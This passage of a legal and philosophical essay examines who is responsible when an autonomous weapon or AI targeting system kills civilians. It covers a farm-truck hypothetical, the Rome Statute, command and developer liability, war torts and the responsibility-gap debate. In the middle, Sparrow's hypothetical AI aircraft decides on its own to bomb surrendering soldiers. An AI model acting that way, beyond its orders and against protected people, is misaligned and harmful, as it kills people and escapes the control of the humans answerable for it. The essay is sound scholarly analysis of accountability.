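Suppose a farmer and his daughter are driving a flatbed truck loaded with irrigation pipes along a road near the front. An army's software mistakes the pipes for launch tubes and labels the truck a rocket launcher, with 92 percent confidence. A drone destroys the truck and kills them both. The drone also carries an ordinary daylight camera, which would have shown the pipes clearly.

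In the first version of this story, the army uses a slowed system. It shows an operator a thermal image and the label, and it cannot attack for 30 seconds. The operator looks at the image and approves the strike.

In the second version, the system acts faster than a human could. An hour earlier, a commander authorised it to attack rocket launchers within an area of 25 square kilometres whenever its confidence exceeded 90 percent. It finds the truck and hits it within two seconds, before anyone has seen it.

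### The state

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The operator's approval and the commander's settings are both acts of the armed forces, so the state is responsible whichever of them led to the strike. The state also cannot shift responsibility to the software, which is part of its equipment. If the attack was unlawful, the state must make full reparation, which usually means paying compensation.

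The harder question is whether the attack was unlawful. Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that misidentifying a target does not automatically break the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets. Much depends on whether the attackers met their duty to take precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. It also requires an attack to stop if the target turns out to be civilian.

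With the slowed system, the operator had 30 seconds and a daylight camera but didn't use the camera. If switching to it was feasible, the army failed to take a precaution. With the fast system, nobody could check this truck, so the army had to take precautions earlier. It could have tested the software on loaded farm vehicles, watched the road for traffic or authorised a smaller area.

Choosing the fast system may itself have broken the duty. Allowing only two seconds might be justified against a launcher about to fire, but if the army could have kept the truck in view for ten minutes, a system that waited for a person was a feasible alternative.

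Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, wants designers to limit autonomous weapons to speeds at which people can apply the law while the weapons operate. Otherwise, Saxon argues, people will at best be "programmers of the law", which is a poor substitute for legal reasoning. This argument applies better to the truck than to a ship's gun firing at a missile, because the ship's crew has little left to reason about once it knows what the object is.

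Even with a good case, the family may get nothing. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for their losses in war. Reparation normally passes between states, and the farmer's government may be too weak to demand it or may have fired the weapon itself. Iran, for example, took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction before the two governments settled. Hathaway and Squires (2026) add in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that civilians often receive no compensation even when the state has acted unlawfully.

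### The person who launches the attack

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it hard to convict individuals. Under Article 30, a crime requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". For the war crime of attacking civilians, the person must also intentionally direct the attack at civilians.

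Additional Protocol I uses a different word, "wilfully", which lawyers have interpreted to include recklessness. A reckless person sees a risk of unlawful harm and takes it anyway. Many European legal systems have a related concept called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that the harm may happen and accepts that possibility.

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) takes the view that Article 30 excludes both, and cites the ICC's judgment in the *Katanga* case. Bo agrees that it excludes recklessness but reports that lawyers still disagree about *dolus eventualis*. The outcome for the truck could therefore depend on which treaty a court applies:

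| What the person thought about the truck | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| It was civilian, and they wanted to hit it | War crime | War crime |
| It was almost certainly civilian | War crime | War crime |
| It might well be civilian, but they accepted the risk | Probably not a war crime, though lawyers disagree | War crime |
| It was a launcher, because they carelessly failed to check | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
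| It was a launcher, after a reasonable check | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

The United States has ratified neither treaty, though the ICC can try Americans for crimes committed on the territory of a member state. National law may also go further than either treaty. American military law, for example, punishes causing an unlawful death through culpable negligence, so a soldier who has committed no war crime may still face a criminal charge.

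With the slowed system, a prosecutor would naturally start with the operator, the one person who looked at this truck and approved the attack. If the operator honestly believed the truck was a launcher, there was no war crime, even if the belief was careless. If the operator had said over the radio that it might be a farm truck but approved the strike, the outcome would depend on how the court resolved the dispute over recklessness.

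With the fast system, nobody believed anything about this truck. The prosecutor has to ask what the commander knew about the system an hour earlier. Suppose tests had shown that in one attack out of fifty, the system destroys a civilian vehicle. For any single attack, the commander accepts a 2 percent risk, which is far from knowing that civilians will die. But if the commander authorises 200 attacks, the chance of at least one such mistake is

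1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

The commander can then be almost certain that the system will destroy a civilian vehicle, without knowing which one or when. A prosecutor might argue that the resulting death was bound to occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that any general in a long war can be equally certain that some soldier will make a fatal mistake. The defence seems to have the better argument under present law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reads international criminal law as requiring intent tied to a specific attack. Bo (2025) noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so the courts had not had to choose between these arguments.

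Accepting recklessness as enough would not solve the whole problem. An earlier article by Bo, which the Asser Institute summarises in *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, concludes that when people and machines work together, even *dolus eventualis* would often be too demanding a test. One reason is that a person can accept a risk only if they notice it. In the truck example, an operator with automation bias may trust the label so completely that the possibility of a farm truck never occurs to them. Recklessness therefore becomes harder to prove as operators rely more on the machine.

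### Failing to stop the attack

An operator can also contribute to a death by doing nothing. Suppose the fast system sends live video, and the operator recognises the pipes while the drone is still diving but does not press the abort button.

The duty to take precautions required the operator to stop the attack, but Bo points out that neither the Rome Statute nor Additional Protocol I makes a breach of that duty a war crime in itself. The prosecutor would have to show that failing to stop an unlawful attack amounts to committing one.

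Most national criminal codes allow liability for an omission where the person had a duty to act. Additional Protocol I also obliges states to repress serious breaches that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. Liability for omissions also usually applies to crimes defined by their result. It therefore fits the Protocol's version of the crime of attacking civilians, which requires death or serious injury, better than the Rome Statute's version, which is complete once someone directs an attack at civilians.

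The operator must also have been able to act. Nobody can recognise pipes and press a button within two seconds, so the supervisor of a fast system may have a good defence. That defence would not protect a commander who relied on the button as a safeguard while knowing that the supervisor could never use it.

Bo identifies a further gap for indiscriminate attacks, which strike military and civilian objects without distinction. She thinks autonomous weapons are more likely to lead to these than to deliberate attacks on civilians. Yet neither treaty has a war crime that directly matches the ban on indiscriminate attacks. International courts have filled the gap by treating some of them as attacks on civilians, as the ICC did in the *Ntaganda* case. But failing to aim an attack properly is different from aiming it at civilians.

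This matters most if the fast system cannot reliably tell launchers from trucks. A commander who releases it over a busy road may have launched an indiscriminate attack even without wanting to kill any farmer. It is unclear how unreliable the system would have to be. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 percent would make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and finds no agreement among states.

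### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control. The prosecutor must prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, such as company managers, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

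Command responsibility suits the slowed system reasonably well because the operator is a human subordinate whom the commander can train, supervise and discipline. If an operator knowingly approved strikes on farm trucks, and the commander ignored complaints about it, both could be guilty. But if the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, so Article 28 does not apply.

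Command responsibility fits poorly when the "subordinate" is a fast automated weapon. A machine has no intent, so it cannot commit a war crime. The commander cannot punish it and may be unable to prevent an attack that lasts two seconds. It is also unclear what should count as a warning to the commander. If one drone mistakes pipes for launch tubes, every drone with the same software probably has the same fault, but a commander in another unit may never hear about it.

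Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, reports in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that nearly all scholars on both sides of the debate accept that command responsibility does not cover machine subordinates. But he argues that the doctrine still covers the people who program and operate the machine. The prosecutor need not name the guilty subordinate, because the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Orić* case that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

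That solves the problem of finding the guilty person in a large team, but it doesn't help if nobody in the team is guilty. If there is no guilty human between the commander who activated the fast system and the attack, the prosecutor has to treat the commander as the attacker and prove intent and knowledge. A commander whose operator committed a crime can be guilty under the "should have known" standard, which is easier to prove. Replacing the operator with a machine may therefore make the commander harder to convict.

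### The developer and the supplier

If an engineer knew that the software confused irrigation pipes with launch tubes and said nothing, the fault is the same whether the system is the slowed one or the fast one. But with the slowed system, the supplier can argue that the operator's approval was the real cause of the deaths, while with the fast system it can blame only the commander's settings. Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen, and warns that nobody may be able to trace the cause if the software's reasoning is opaque. She also asks whether officials who review the legality of new weapons could be liable.

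In a similar example from Heller, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know that it could not tell the difference, but the programmer did. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

This seems hasty, because aiding a crime normally requires that someone commit one, and the officer in the example did not. Heller himself makes this point about command responsibility. The Rome Statute also requires a person who aids a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it, and the programmer may only have wanted to meet a deadline. The Statute would instead allow a prosecutor to argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, but the prosecutor would then have to prove the programmer's own intent.

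Thomas Weigend, an emeritus professor of criminal law at Cologne, describes a stronger case against developers in *Yapay zeka destekli hedef belirlemede savaş suçu sorumluluğu insanlarda kalıyor*, a Turkish news report. If developers deliver a system they know is uncontrollable and likely to cause great harm, a prosecutor could argue that they caused the resulting deaths intentionally. Few engineers will have that knowledge, and written evidence of it will be even rarer.

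The family could also sue the company for money, which would not require proof of a war crime. Defence contractors in the United States have long had protection from such suits. A 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle*, shields a contractor when the government directed it "to do the very thing challenged in the lawsuit", in the words of FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield*. Some courts went further and blocked nearly all claims arising from combat zones.

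In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that broader protection in *Hencely v. Fluor*. Winston Tyler Hencely, a former soldier, sued the contractor Fluor over a 2016 suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, the bomber worked for Fluor, and Hencely alleged that the company had been negligent. The Court let the suit proceed by a 6–3 vote, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026). Federal law blocks such a claim only if the contractor's conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision".

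If the army told the supplier to set the confidence threshold at 90 percent, the threshold was probably the military's own decision, and the supplier would keep its protection. If the contract required tests on loaded farm trucks and the supplier skipped them, *Hencely* would help the farmer's family, but they would still face obstacles. Hencely was an American soldier suing over services at a base, while the family would be foreigners suing over the design of a weapon. And because *Boyle* concerned the purchase of equipment, its protection may still matter more to weapons makers.

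### Is the gap any larger than before?

Heller thinks the worry about accountability is "overstated". He accepts that an autonomous weapon will sometimes kill civilians in a way no one foresaw, and that no one will then be criminally responsible. But the law already treats human mistakes the same way. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank and attacks it has not committed a war crime. Heller thinks accountability is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they cause more of these unpunishable errors than soldiers do.

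He also thinks a commander may be able to plead ignorance the first time a system attacks a farm truck. The plea is much less convincing the second time if the commander kept using the system without changing anything.

Heller's test is fair, but it should include the total number of errors as well as the error rate. If soldiers misidentify the target in 5 percent of attacks, they make 50 mistakes in 1,000 attacks. A machine that does so in only 2 percent makes 200 mistakes if it is cheap and fast enough to carry out 10,000 attacks. Four times as many mistakes may then go unpunished, even though the machine is more accurate in each attack. More attacks might also win the war sooner, so this does not settle whether the machine is worse overall.

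Bo objects to the comparison itself, because reliable figures on human targeting errors are scarce and most errors involve both people and machines. The operator who approved the strike on the truck made a human mistake, but it began with the software's label. Bo also does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. She thinks armed forces too readily use the word "mistake" for failures that run through the whole targeting process. She expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to ask which risks a person could have foreseen and understood.

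She may be right about where the law should go, but the wording of the Rome Statute limits how far judges can move it in that direction. Making negligence a war crime would close much of the gap in responsibility. It would also expose many soldiers to prosecution for errors in a setting where lethal accidents are common, and prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge. Bo sees a danger that they will choose the wrong person even under current law. After some aviation accidents, investigators blamed the pilot although automated systems had taken over much of the flying, and a court might likewise blame the weapon's operator.

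The lawyers in the Turkish report disagree about whether there is a gap in responsibility. Weigend warns that children could be killed and nobody held responsible. Renato Wolf of the University of Queensland answers that states and commanders decide which weapons to buy, test and use, so if they do not understand what a weapon will do, "that is their fault". Both could be right about the truck, because the army may have been at fault for using a system it did not understand even if a criminal court had no one to convict.

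### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes to deal with such cases through compensation. A tort is a wrong for which one party must pay another, whether or not it is also a crime. Under the scheme of "war torts" she sets out in *War Torts*, states would pay for civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, even if their acts were lawful. The scheme would cover all weapons, and prosecutors could still bring charges for war crimes.

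The farmer's family would have a claim in both versions of the story. They would not need to prove what the operator thought, what the commander knew or whether the army should have used the daylight camera. They would still have to show whose drone it was, which can be difficult when both sides fly similar ones.

Crootof also expects the cost to encourage states to be more careful. If the army made 200 attacks with the 2 percent error rate and each mistake killed two people, eight people would die. At about $213,000 per death, roughly what the United States paid for each victim of Flight 655, the army would owe $1.7 million. An extra camera check that halved the errors would save about $850,000, so an army that cared only about money would add the check if it cost less than that. A weakness of the proposal is that a wealthy state might decide it would rather pay than slow down its attacks.

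Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that liability close to strict liability, which does not depend on fault, is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the laws of war. An army might object to paying for a lawful attack if the enemy had deliberately parked a launcher beside a farmhouse. Legal defences could address some of these cases. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, considers possible defences, the kinds of harm that should count, and the standard for proving causation.

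The greater difficulty is political, because the states that would have to agree to the scheme are the ones that would pay. But they may find it easier to accept a payment that does not imply a crime, as the United States did after Flight 655.

### Rules that do not depend on one person's intent

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued in November 2026 that the law relies too heavily on a single person's decision. He says attacks increasingly arise from the interaction of many sensors and machines. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only the choices people made before launch can matter for liability, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards what its sensors had detected. He wants enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

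The first demand partly repeats existing law, since a state can already be responsible without proof that any individual committed a crime. Existing law lacks more specific duties and a dependable way to enforce that responsibility. A rule could require the army to test its software on civilian vehicles, keep records of the results and stop using the system after a certain number of errors. The farmer's family could then point to a broken rule without having to prove what anyone was thinking.

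Such duties would also help with Castellanos-Jankiewicz's case of a drone that no one can observe. A rule could forbid the army to launch a drone where farm trucks are likely to pass if it cannot know what the drone will find. Present law already requires the commander to take precautions before an unobserved flight, but a breach of a clear prohibition would be easier to prove than a breach of the duty to do what was "feasible".

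Liability for companies would be a bigger change. The Rome Statute covers only natural persons, so the ICC cannot try the supplier of the drone's software, and a civil suit may fail if the military approved the feature that caused the deaths. New rules would have to divide the cost between a supplier that concealed a fault and an army that knew about it and used the system anyway, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not say how.

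## Can moral responsibility go missing?

A criminal court may have nobody to convict because of the way a treaty defines a crime. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that weapons choosing their own targets could do something terrible for which no human deserves blame. If they are right, better laws would not close the responsibility gap, because anyone a court convicted would be blameless.

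### The argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, developed the idea using civilian machines as examples. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its user through the operating manual, which sets out how the machine will behave. The same is true of a candle, although its manual is unwritten. If the candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

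A machine that keeps learning while in use does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a valuable meeting. By then the lift has changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. The delay may not even be a defect, since software that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes. Matthias thinks people will not give up such machines, so he wants a new moral and legal approach to the harm they cause.

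Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and reached a different conclusion. He imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not misidentified them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to try instead, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

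1. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what the aircraft chose to do.
2. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
3. The aircraft is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine.
4. There is no other candidate.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible for the people it kills.

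It follows that armies should not use such weapons. Sparrow defends the fifth premise by arguing that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He adds that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that the rules of war can guide conduct only if somebody is responsible for following them.

Sparrow's argument does not apply to every automated weapon. He accepts that the commander is responsible when an existing missile goes astray, as with an artillery shell. He also accepts that requiring human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for some time, though he expects armies to drop that requirement as combat speeds up and enemies jam radio links.

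Speed gives armies a reason to take people out of the decision to fire, but it does not create the responsibility gap Sparrow describes. On his account, a captain would be responsible for a ship's gun that fires within a second according to fixed rules, but there might be nobody responsible for a robot that spent an hour choosing its own aims. Requiring human approval does not completely solve the problem. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display shows objects that software has already marked as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the software was wrong.

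### Could the programmers have foreseen it?

Sparrow excuses the programmers partly because they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. But a warning only moves the responsibility to the buyer. More importantly, he argues, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

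The comparison between programmers and parents is imperfect, because parents do not design their children for a job or choose their abilities. It also matters what the programmers had to foresee. People who build an armed machine that can revise its own aims can predict that it may adopt a bad one, even though nobody could predict that the aircraft would bomb this column on this day.

Matthias rejects a similar reply in a footnote. He says that even if 97 percent of lifts perform almost perfectly, that figure does not help establish who is responsible when one fails. He seems right about the single failure, but the figure does help show whether it was reasonable to put the lifts into service. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning.

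He adds that there may be no safer alternative to a learning machine. His examples include a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas where no experienced pathologist is available. It will wrongly diagnose cancer in some healthy people, but without it nobody there would get a diagnosis. An army is less often in that position, because it can usually use a different weapon, wait, or leave the target alone.

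### Did the commander lose control?

Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers. Children make real choices, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. They argue that it is negligent to give people a dangerous task they are not competent to do, such as letting a learner driver take a car out alone. They think a commander who sends out a robot that is not competent for its task is responsible for the same reason.

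Simpson and Müller concede that responsibility can be missing in other cases. Two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993. On their view, if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But the commander, unlike those parents, has armed the robot and sent it to fight.

Kony wanted unjust killings, while Sparrow's commander wanted a lawful attack. Simpson and Müller doubt that this difference changes who is responsible, since negligence is enough for responsibility. But it does seem to change how much blame the person deserves. An officer who releases an unpredictable aircraft has taken an unjustified risk, which is bad but not as bad as ordering a massacre of prisoners. If a pilot had bombed the column, somebody would deserve blame for the massacre itself, whereas with the robot, perhaps nobody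 deserves blame for anything worse than recklessness.

On this reply, someone is responsible, but their blame may not account for all the blame the killing seems to warrant. Whether this leaves a real gap depends on what the robot did. If it made a choice in the way a pilot does, some blame is missing. If it only malfunctioned in a way that looked like a choice, then a reckless launch had a terrible result, and the officer's blame may be all the blame there is.

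### Can a machine be to blame?

Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. He thinks these would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that meant people would owe it amends if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to be destroyed would be no better than sending a soldier to die. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

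Courts punish companies even though companies cannot suffer. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) argue in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a fine works because it hurts the people who would have shared the company's profits, whereas a robot has nobody inside it to feel the loss.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, gives a simpler reason for not blaming machines. He holds that present and near-future systems do not decide or act, but only turn inputs into outputs. If so, the aircraft is not to blame, but it also cannot have taken the decision away from the commander. Sparrow's argument needs a machine that is enough of a decision-maker to relieve the commander of responsibility, but not enough of one to bear responsibility itself. In 2007 Sparrow placed existing weapons well below that range. He thought it easy to imagine machines reaching it, but hard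 to imagine them advancing beyond it and becoming able to bear responsibility.

### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Many people help to put a weapon into the field, so it is easy to doubt the claim that no one else could be responsible. Simpson and Müller would spread responsibility for an unjust killing up the chain of command and, in a well-governed state, to politicians.

People who share responsibility can each be fully to blame. If ten officials each skip a test that would have revealed a fatal fault, none of them can claim only a tenth of the blame, since any one of them could have prevented the deaths. Blame is harder to assign when everyone is fairly careful. If ten officials each accept an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent. Perhaps no official would have approved a risk that large, but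 each had to approve only their own 1 percent. An army can prevent this by making one person responsible for the total risk.

Champagne and Tonkens propose that, before the robots are used, a person of high military or political standing publicly agree to answer for everything they do, even without any other link to a particular killing. They call this "blank check" responsibility. They argue that people can create a link by agreeing on it, as they do when they let a word stand for a thing. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair, and the official gets the prestige of the office in return. They do not endorse using the robots.

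The proposal would give officials a strong reason to test a robot properly or not deploy it. It is less convincing as an account of blame. If a court let a mother serve her son's sentence for murder, it would be imprisoning someone who did not commit the crime. An official who signs despite an unreasonable risk may deserve blame, but that official is already responsible for a reckless decision, so the blank check adds little. Commanders who sign one of Devitt's advance control directives are in a different position, because they are supposed to understand the system before they accept responsibility for it.

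### Accidents without a culprit

Perhaps nobody is to blame for some deaths, and this is not new. In an example from Matthias, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. People might be able to treat the failure of a lift whose control system learns in the same way.

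Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. So the dispute is partly about how often no one could be held responsible for a death, and whether anyone had a duty to prevent it.

Simpson and Müller try to distinguish failures that are someone's fault from those that are nobody's by using what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. Suppose a bridge collapses. If a driver took a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge fell in a flood expected once in 300 years, and building it to survive such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is at fault.

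They apply the same scheme to armed robots. Governments would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robots only in suitable conditions. People who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if everyone fulfilled their duties, and the standard allowed the robots to kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company may when a useful medicine has a rare side effect.

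This sounds like permission to kill civilians, so it matters a great deal how strict the standard is. Simpson and Müller require that the robots expose civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

A policy can be unfair even if it reduces total deaths. Simpson and Müller discuss a case in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. A policy that cut expected deaths to 11 by making one million of those people five times less safe would be hard to justify to that million. Robots remove the danger to the attacker's soldiers but expose civilians on the other side to a new one, which might seem similarly unfair. Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians would also be safer than in a war fought only by people. They compare the robots to a dam that might burst but protects a valley from worse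 floods.

The reply works only if the civilians really are safer, which Simpson and Müller call a deep and difficult question. As with Heller's test, the number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. It also takes time to find out whether a robot meets the standard. Suppose the standard allows one civilian death per 100 combatants, and three civilians die in the first 100. If deaths occur independently, a robot that just meets the standard will do at least that badly about 8 percent of the time, so a commander could plausibly blame bad luck. The chance of nine or more civilian deaths in the first 300 is only about 0.4 percent, so that excuse would then hardly be plausible.

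If robots turned out to be safer, refusing to use them could also be blameworthy. Filler argues that commanders who choose a familiar but less discriminating method over a well-constrained AI system accept avoidable harm. He also holds that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. This fits an army that fields a weapon it has barely tested, but it is too strong for the case of the bridge in the flood.

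### Control without a person in the loop

Wood argues that a person can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. He uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, control and responsibility depend on the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent user who knows this will keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. If the user wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, each attack on such a vehicle carries out that intention. Wood calls a weapon used this way a "will-extending" system.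 If it hits a bulldozer despite these precautions, the user still controlled the weapon, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without knowing exactly who is inside.

Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand their judgment over to a machine. His leading example is decision-support software. An officer who sees the machine's recommendation first may have trouble thinking about the target in any other terms, and officers who trust the machine more than themselves may stop making moral choices even though they press the button. He does not think all such software has this effect, since much depends on its design and the officers' training.

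By this test, an officer in the loop may have less control than a user whose weapon is out of the loop. The intelligence officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender approved every target, but they contributed far less judgment than someone who spends a day deciding where an anti-tank weapon may search for targets. Speed does not determine control either. Wood holds that a longer gap between launch and impact calls for more precautions but does not by itself remove control. The anti-tank weapon's final attack may take a second or less, but that does not change what its user decided.

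Wood shows that many weapons operating without supervision leave no responsibility gap, but he assumes that armies act in good faith and that users understand their weapons. He also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, the kind of machine that worried Matthias, so his argument does not rule out a gap for them.

He also sets a low bar for control. In one of his examples, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is merely using it criminally. This helps to explain why we blame the shooter. But this kind of control does little to protect the people below, and those who demand meaningful human control mostly want it to prevent such deaths.

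The distinction also seems to describe how people use a system more than the system itself. A commander who accepts whatever target settings the software suggests has offloaded the decision, even if the weapon follows those settings perfectly. An analyst who starts an independent investigation from a list of suggested targets has not offloaded it.

### When the system shapes the person

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people can direct these systems from outside. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), she rejects the common view of technology as a neutral tool that simply carries out its user's instructions. She sees an AI-dependent weapon as a network of sensors, software, screens and people, and argues that working inside it changes what people notice and which choices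 they consider.

One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme to help ground vehicle crews find and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest", and a person chooses among them. The Army stresses that the machine does not pull the trigger, but Schwarz argues that the moral problem begins earlier, when software selects what the person will look at and leaves them a few options and little time. She criticises the technology's underlying logic of speed and efficiency more than the approval procedures themselves. Those procedures can still mislead, because they assume a capacity for moral judgment that the system has reduced.

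Her September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, criticises the procedures more directly. Scholars and officials have put great effort into "responsible AI", she writes, but they mostly ask whether a system complies with the law. She fears that this hollows out ethical thinking. In her account, being responsible means answering to the people affected by an action and treating them as human beings rather than as data points, which even a complete set of compliance forms would not achieve.

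Schwarz and Wood both worry about people who defer to software, but they disagree about the user of a weapon with preset limits. Wood thinks that setting the limits forces the user to consider the whole situation beforehand. Schwarz could answer that the user considers it on a screen, in the system's categories. She seems right that a person who chooses from a list is in a different position from one who searches for a target. But armies have always shaped how soldiers see the enemy, and it is hard to tell how much AI adds. Training and experience made a difference in the experiments on automation bias, which suggests that this narrowing of the user's view is not inevitable.

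Attributing too much to the system is also risky. Commanders who say that the technology shaped their judgment may be both telling the truth and making an excuse. Filler calls AI a possible "moral car wash" because its layers of calculation and confidence scores can let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not really theirs.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a danger opposite to the responsibility gap, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

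Filler describes how moral responsibility could go missing in an army. Operators may be held responsible for systems in which they have no practical ability to intervene, while senior leaders say they lacked the knowledge or control to be responsible. The Army board arguably came close to this after the F/A-18 shootdown, when it wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer even though others had chosen the operating mode and training.

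An army that worries only about the responsibility gap might make the crumple zone worse. The easiest way to ensure that somebody is responsible is to have a person click to approve the machine's decisions. If that person sees only the machine's conclusion and has two seconds to respond, investigators can name someone responsible, but that person had almost no control. Sparrow saw a similar danger in blaming commanders for a robot's choices, which he thought would avoid an injustice to the dead only by risking one to the officer. The blank check at least puts the burden on a powerful person who has agreed to it, while the operator in a crumple zone is usually junior and may not know about the arrangement.

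The experiments on supervisors and drivers suggest that the public might go along with blaming the operator, although people also consider who broke a norm. An operator's reputation may therefore depend on whether people learn who set the two-second limit.

Douer and Meyer's measure could help to show that an operator had little influence over a system. It could not excuse an operator who approved an attack without looking at the target, despite having a clear view of it, enough time and the power to refuse. Elish's idea does not excuse that operator either, because it applies only to people who could not have done better.

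## What rules have governments set or proposed?

A rule that merely requires someone at the console can put that person in the "moral crumple zone", where they are blamed for actions of the system they had little control over. A more useful rule would specify what the person must do before an attack and who is responsible for the attack. It would also have to address weapons that fire too fast for anyone to follow.

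As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, and some governments have added their own policies. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a 2012 American policy as arguably the first official reference to human control.

### Judgment and control in Directive 3000.09

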